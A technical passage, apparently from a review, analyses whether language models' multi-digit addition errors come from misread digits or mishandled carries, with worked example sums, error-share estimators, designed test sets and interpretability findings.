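The rise from 3 to 38 percent does not measure the share of failures due to carrying, because the program does much more than draw attention to distant digits. It finds the deciding column, works out the carry, and steers the model accordingly. When no carry is due, blocking attention in effect supplies that answer. The result shows that help with carries is valuable, but not whether the model had failed to find the deciding digits or had found them and worked out the wrong carry from them.

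Long carry chains cannot account for most of the original failures. In about 14 percent of random 20-digit sums, no column above the units has a raw sum of 9, so the carry into each column depends only on the column immediately to its right. Mistral-7B gets such carries right about 99 percent of the time on short sums, and at that rate it would get all 20 right in nearly 80 percent of these easy sums. But even if every 20-digit sum it solved were an easy one, it would have solved only about 22 percent of the easy sums. Something besides the carry rule gets worse with length, and finding the digits is the obvious candidate.

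Wang and colleagues' own classification of errors supports the same conclusion. Missed carries were the most common error in short sums, but as the numbers got longer, misalignments made up the vast majority. They say that their intervention addresses only missed and invented carries. But the rise in accuracy at 20 digits means that it corrected at least 36 percent of the wrong answers. If more than 64 percent of those answers were misalignments, the intervention must have corrected some misalignments too, or some apparent misalignments were really carry errors.

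A cleaner test would increase attention to the deciding column whether or not it produces a carry, so the model would still have to compute the carry itself. If accuracy recovered, the fault would lie in finding the column; otherwise, it would lie in what the model had stored there or how it used that information.

Training can teach a model to find the deciding column by itself. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma2-2B on sums with carry chains, similar-looking sums in which nothing carries, and random sums of up to 80 digits. The model developed one head that brings together the two digits of a column and another that attends directly to the column where the carry is decided. Blocking either head cut accuracy on carries through three columns of 9 from 99.7 percent to between 52 and 55 percent, but did not reduce it when the carry passed through only one. Accuracy still dropped sharply on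 chains longer than those in training. In standard order, then, a long carry chain poses its own lookup problem, and a model can fail at it even when it has been trained on numbers of that length.

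## Inferring the cause from a wrong answer, and where that fails

With commercial models, outsiders usually have nothing but the wrong answers and have to reason backwards from them to the fault. The reasoning runs like this:

- If a model adds correctly but finds the wrong digits, it writes a correct sum of wrongly paired digits.
- If a model finds the right digits but carries incorrectly, it writes digits that are off by one.
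- These two kinds of answer look different.
- The answer therefore reveals whether the model failed to find the digits or failed to carry.

Bie and colleagues infer the cause cautiously, calling a wrong answer "consistent with" a misalignment or a failed carry. Wen and colleagues go further and use the digit the model wrote to work out which carry it must have used. They assume that the model summed the column correctly, but their own checks found that in a minority of errors it had not.

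The argument also depends on each wrong answer having only one fault, either a misalignment or a carry error. It is most reliable when a whole operand is shifted, because no carry error would turn 529801 into 3655186. Most of the errors that are hard to classify begin in a single column.

### Twenty ways to misread one digit

In 347265 + 182536 = 529801, every digit has one or two neighbours within its own operand, which makes 20 possible neighbour reads. Suppose that the misread digit also sets the carry, so that the model correctly adds two slightly wrong numbers. In 13 of the 20 cases, the first wrong digit from the left is off by one. Seven answers pass the close-carry test, and one is identical in every digit to the result of a carry error. Four of the cases:

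| Misread | Answer | First wrong digit | Full sum to its right | Resemblance to a carry error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 for 4 in the ten-thousands | 519801 | 1 for 2 | 9 | A missed carry, but no carry was due |
| 7 for 2 in the hundreds | 530301 | 3 for 2 | 9 | An invented carry, except for the hundreds digit |
| 3 for 6 in the units | 529798 | 7 for 8 | 10 | A missed carry, except for the units digit |
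| 5 for 6 in the tens | 529791 | 7 for 8 | 10 | A missed carry, in every digit |

The error in 519801 can't be a missed carry, because the digits in the next column, the thousands, add up to 9 and produce no carry. This check catches about half of the random misreads that are off by one, since only half of all columns receive a carry.

In 529798, the misread digit is two columns to the right of the first wrong digit. Reading 3 instead of 6 makes the units sum 8, which produces no carry, so the tens stay at 9 and the hundreds at 7. To a grader who stops at the hundreds, this looks like a typical close-carry error. Only the last digit, 8 instead of 1, shows that the error has a different cause.

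No check on the answer 529791 can determine which error produced it. Earlier sections derived it from a carry lost at the units, which the close-carry test wrongly places at the tens. But a model that reads the units digit 5 instead of the tens digit 6 when adding the tens column writes the same answer, because 347255 + 182536 is 529791.

The running example is harder than most because it has two close carries in six columns. For random digits, about one visible misread in ten matches a carry error completely. In 20 percent of visible misreads, the misread digit differs from the right one by exactly one, without wrapping round between 0 and 9, and in half of those the direction also fits the carry that was due. A complete match therefore favours a carry error by ten to one, but the cause also depends on how common each fault is. If a model makes ten visible misreads for every carry error,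 a matching answer is equally likely to come from either.

### When the carry is itself a lookup

In standard order, a model has to compute each carry before writing the columns that produce it. To do this, it must find the nearest column to the right whose raw sum is not 9. For the ten-thousands digit of the example, this is the hundreds column (7), so there is no carry. If the model skips past that column and uses the units column (11) instead, it computes a carry and answers 539801.

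That answer is a lookup failure, even though it fits the description of a carry error. The model paired the 4 with the 8, as it should, and wrote a digit that is one too high, but it did so by applying the carry rule correctly to the wrong column. The short lookahead that Baeumel and colleagues propose is a borderline case, because two different faults cause errors on the same sums. A model that never checks beyond the next column has a flawed procedure, while one that tries to check further but reads from the wrong position has a lookup fault.

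A model that writes the units first doesn't have to search for the carry, because it can work out the carry from the digit it just wrote, however long the chain. If errors after runs of 9 disappear when a model learns to write in this order, they were probably caused by a failed search.

Such a comparison needs specially built sums. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026), a study of language models that can fill in digits in any order, used 32-digit numbers. Only about one in 380 random sums of that length has a run of four columns with raw sum 9, so the researchers made separate test sets with minimum chain lengths of up to 28. Even in reversed order, the model still has to look up the digits of the previous column to interpret what it wrote there.

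### Faults of neither kind

A model may have learned a separate rule for each digit position. It would then have no rule for positions beyond those it saw in training, so an error there would not come from pairing the wrong digits or mishandling a carry.

A network could add unseen numbers of familiar length perfectly and still fail on longer ones, if it had learned each column separately. Shintani wrote a simple program that stores the single-column steps from example two-digit sums and combines them to answer new ones. It got every sum right when the test set was a random fifth of all two-digit sums. It got none right when the test sums contained pairs of units digits that had never appeared in the units column of the examples, so it evidently stored the steps for units and tens separately.

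The cut-off answer 129801 is an example. Its first digit is 1 instead of 5 because it holds only the final carry, but the usual inference would count an error of four as a misread. Before repairing this fault in a small network, Shintani measured how much higher the network scored the carry digit than the true digit. At the hundreds place, the difference was 99 to 288 points on the raw scale from which a network computes probabilities. Repairing the fault exposed others, so one wrong answer may also have several causes.

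A model can also write the wrong digit when the correct one can be decoded from its activations. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, examined a two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on sums of three-digit numbers, half of which it had got wrong. Probes recovered each operand digit from an early layer with 88 to 100 percent accuracy, and the correct hundreds digit from the last layers more than 90 percent of the time. Even if all the probe's errors on the hundreds digit fell on sums the model got wrong, the probe was still right on about 80 percent of those sums.

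Sun and colleagues think the probes sharpen partial, noisy information, and do not claim that the model contains a clean answer. Still, a fault in turning that information into an output digit would fit neither branch of the argument.

They also ran the model on nearly all pairs of three-digit numbers with sums below 1,000. Of its 3,329 wrong answers, all but one had a wrong hundreds digit, 66 percent had a wrong tens digit and 16 percent had a wrong units digit. No carry enters the units column, so a carry error alone cannot explain the wrong units digits. The model writes the hundreds digit first, and an error there may have led to errors in the later digits.

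This is a good reason to stop grading at the first wrong digit, as Bie et al. and Wen et al. do, but the grader then ignores the digit that distinguishes 529798 from 529791.

### Estimating the share of carry errors

Individual answers may be ambiguous, but the proportions in a large batch still carry information. Suppose that every error is either a carry error, which is always off by one, or a random misread, which is off by one in 2 cases out of 9. If carry errors make up a share c of the batch, the share that is off by one is

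f = c + (2/9)(1 − c)

which gives

c = (9f − 2) / 7

If 90 percent of the errors are off by one, the estimated carry share is (8.1 − 2)/7, or 87 percent.

The estimate is valid only if each error has a single cause, the misread digit is unrelated to the right one, and the grader looks at the column where the fault occurred. The sums must also have only two operands, because with three a carry can be wrong by two. Differences are taken mod 10, so a 9 in place of a 0 is off by one.

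The assumption about misreads matters most. If a share h of them is off by one, the general formula is c = (f − h)/(1 − h). With f fixed at 90 percent:

| Misreads that are off by one | Estimated carry share |
|---|---|
| 22% (random misread, faulty column graded) | 87% |
| 55% (random misread, first wrong digit from the left graded) | 78% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 0% |

Of Qwen3-4B's errors, 93 percent were off by one. The first rate implies that 91 percent of its errors were carry errors, compared with the 85 percent implied by the earlier estimate of its misreads. The last two rows are more plausible than they look. If most misreads were blends of neighbouring digits that missed by one, we could infer almost nothing about carrying from a batch full of off-by-one digits.

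The direction of the errors gives a way to solve this problem. A missed carry makes a digit one too low and can occur only where a carry was due, while an invented carry makes a digit one too high and can occur only where none was due. Misreads don't depend on whether a carry was due, so they should be off by one equally often in the direction a carry mistake could produce and in the opposite direction. The share of errors caused by carry mistakes is therefore the share that are off by one in the first direction minus the share that are off by one in the opposite direction.

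In a sample of 1,000 errors, 900 might be off by one. If 886 of those are in the direction a carry error can produce and 14 are in the direction it can't, the difference is 872, and the estimate of 87 percent stands. If the split is 800 to 100, the estimate falls to 70 percent. The subtraction works for misreads of any size, but only in reversed order, where the first wrong digit the model writes is normally in the faulty column. In standard order, a misread that flips a carry makes the next column wrong in the same direction as a carry error would. If a carry fails because the model read the wrong column, the method still counts it as a carry error.

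### Sums that separate the causes

An experimenter who can choose the sums does not have to rely on proportions. The simplest design adds numbers that contain only the digits 0 to 4, as in 342210 + 102431 = 444641. No column adds up to more than 8, so there are no carries, and a digit that is one too low cannot be a missed carry. The task is still ordinary addition, whereas Jelassi and colleagues' control changed the task so that carries did not count.

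A model can still invent a carry on such sums, which makes a digit one too high. Misreads are also harder to recognize on these sums, because 40 percent of the visible ones are off by one, up from 22 percent. But off-by-one misreads are equally likely to be too high or too low, so an excess of digits that are one too high points to invented carries.

Success on these sums does not prove that carries caused the failures elsewhere, because the answer also never gains a leading digit, which is another known difficulty. Failure on them can also mislead, because using only five different digits makes repeated sequences more common. A 20-digit number then contains about seven matching pairs of two-digit sequences, compared with about two when all ten digits are used, so a model that finds its place by matching content will lose it more often.

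Another design makes one operand a single repeated digit, as in 347265 + 444444 = 791709. If the model reads a neighbouring digit of the second operand instead of the correct one, the answer does not change. Shifting the whole operand changes only the ends of the answer, giving 391709 after a shift to the right and 4791705 after a shift to the left. If errors in the middle of the answer are much rarer than with random operands, the model was probably misreading that operand when its digits varied.

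The choice of repeated digit can spoil the comparison by changing how often columns carry. With 222222, a column produces a carry without an incoming one only if the other digit is 8 or 9, so carry errors would also become rarer. Using 4s in half the sums and 5s in the other half restores the usual proportions: 45 percent of columns always carry, 45 percent never do, and 10 percent have a raw sum of 9. Long runs of one digit are also hard to copy, and a model that drops one of the six 4s gives 391709, the same answer it would give if it had shifted the operand. Misreads of the first operand still change the answer in all these sums, so the test has to be repeated with the operands' roles exchanged.

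For carries, the most extreme pair is 444444 + 555555 = 999999 and 444445 + 555555 = 1000000, where one units digit decides every place. Some wrong answers to the second sum are informative:

| Answer | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| 999990 | The model read the final 5 when writing the units, but lost the carry |
| 999999 | The model read the final 5 as a 4, or made the last digit match the others |
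| 100000 | The model handled the carry but left out a zero |

In standard order, failure on this pair may mean that the model did not find the units column in time, which is a lookup problem. The pair also doesn't distinguish a short lookahead from a noisy carry estimate, since either would make the first digit wrong about half the time. A pretrained model might also recognize the pattern and answer without adding. Mixed digits make that less likely and keep the same dependence on the last digit, as in 362718 + 637281 = 999999 and 362718 + 637282 = 1000000.

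A follow-up sum can sometimes show which error produced an ambiguous answer. After the answer 529791, one could change the final 5 of the first operand to a 7, which makes the correct sum 529803. A model that again loses the carry out of the units will write 529793. A model that again uses the units digit in the tens column will write 529813, because the misread 7 is higher than the 6 it replaces. The test works only if the model repeats the error, so in practice one would change many sums this way and compare how often each answer appears.

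### Does the model add in columns at all?

Every step so far assumes the model does something like column addition. If it does not, "misalignment" and "carry error" may still describe the wrong answers well without corresponding to any error inside the model.

The order in which networks learn the answer's digits is one reason for doubt. Column addition starts with the units, but in *Shattered Compositionality* (Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues, 2026), small networks trained to add four numbers of up to three digits learned the highest digit first and worked down, even when they wrote the units first. The same happened with other positional encodings, in networks up to ten times larger and in a pretrained model with a billion parameters. Writing out intermediate steps did not produce a clean order from the units up.

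Zhao and colleagues explain this by how much one operand's digit narrows down the answer's digit in the same column. In a random sum of two numbers, if one operand has a 7 in the thousands column, the thousands digit of the answer is still equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. If the column is known to produce no carry, that digit can only be 7, 8 or 9. The network can therefore learn the lower digits only after it has partly learned the carries above them.

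To test this, they replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random digit from 0 to 3. No other digit depends on that one in column addition, so a network learning the schoolbook method should have failed only on the thousands digit. But most of the lower digits stayed near chance accuracy even after hundreds of thousands of training steps. The lower digits also stayed at chance when they kept the labels correct but did not train on the thousands digit, so the random labels were not the cause.

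This is strong evidence about how these networks learn but weaker evidence about the method they end up using, because a network could learn a column rule from the highest digit down, and Zhao and colleagues did not look inside the finished networks. In a half-trained network's wrong answers, the lower digits are near-guesses, which look like random misreads even when the network attended to the right digits.

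The evidence from pretrained models is more direct. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) traced short calculations through four language models, including two versions of Llama 3. In the 8-billion-parameter version, about 200 neurons (single units of the feed-forward network) in each of the later layers did most of the computation. The researchers matched 91 percent of the most important neurons to simple patterns, such as an even first operand or a result between 150 and 180. Many of these neurons slightly raised the scores of answers that fit their pattern. Switching off the neurons whose patterns matched a given calculation reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of other neurons.

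Such a model can fail without misplacing a digit or losing a carry. Nikankin and colleagues found that wrong answers arose because the matching neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total, not because there were too few of them. For example, in 347 + 182 = 529, one group of neurons might favour results between 500 and 550 while another favours results ending in 9. The answer 539 would satisfy both. It would also pass the close-carry test, since the tens digit is one too high and the units add up to 9, even though the model never computed a carry.

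These models read each number as one token, and Nikankin and colleagues say that models with one token per digit might work differently. To add longer numbers, a model with three-digit tokens must also pair up the tokens somehow, however it adds each pair. Singh and Strouse took GPT-3.5's regular fourth-digit errors as a sign of an underlying algorithm, and both groups could be right if the model uses patterns to add within tokens and a procedure to connect them. Differences in training may also matter. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* attributes the lack of a systematic carry in large pretrained models to training data that did not require them to learn one, and reports that its own small multiplication network did form an explicit carry.

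Even when researchers can decode a carry from a model's activations, the model may not use it to compute the answer. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) decoded carries from Olmo-3-7B, an open model, on sums of up to six digits. Dalton then took pairs of sums with opposite carries into one column and swapped the part of the activations that seemed to hold the carry, choosing the sums so that only one answer digit should change. The model produced the complete predicted answer in 1.6 percent of 64 pairs at an early stage of fine-tuning and in 12.5 percent at the final stage. A cruder swap of whole activations never produced it.

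Similar swaps worked in the small addition networks of Quirke and colleagues, so the method can succeed where a clear carry exists. Dalton leaves open whether Olmo spreads the carry over many places or the swaps missed it. He knows of no work that has shown a conventional algorithm in a reasoning model.

Wrong answers could provide some evidence of whether a model missed a carry or confused digits of similar size. If it sums a column correctly but misses the carry into it, about one such error in ten should turn a correct 0 into a 9, because one raw sum in ten ends in 9. If it confuses digits of similar size, it should almost never make that error. Wen and colleagues report that 0 and 9 lie far apart in Qwen3-4B's activations and argue that this makes such errors unlikely, but they give no count. A fair count would need a model that writes the units digit first. When a model writes the leftmost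 digit first, missing the carry into a column with a raw sum of 9 usually makes the digit to its left wrong too, so a grader who stops at the first wrong digit never reaches the 9.
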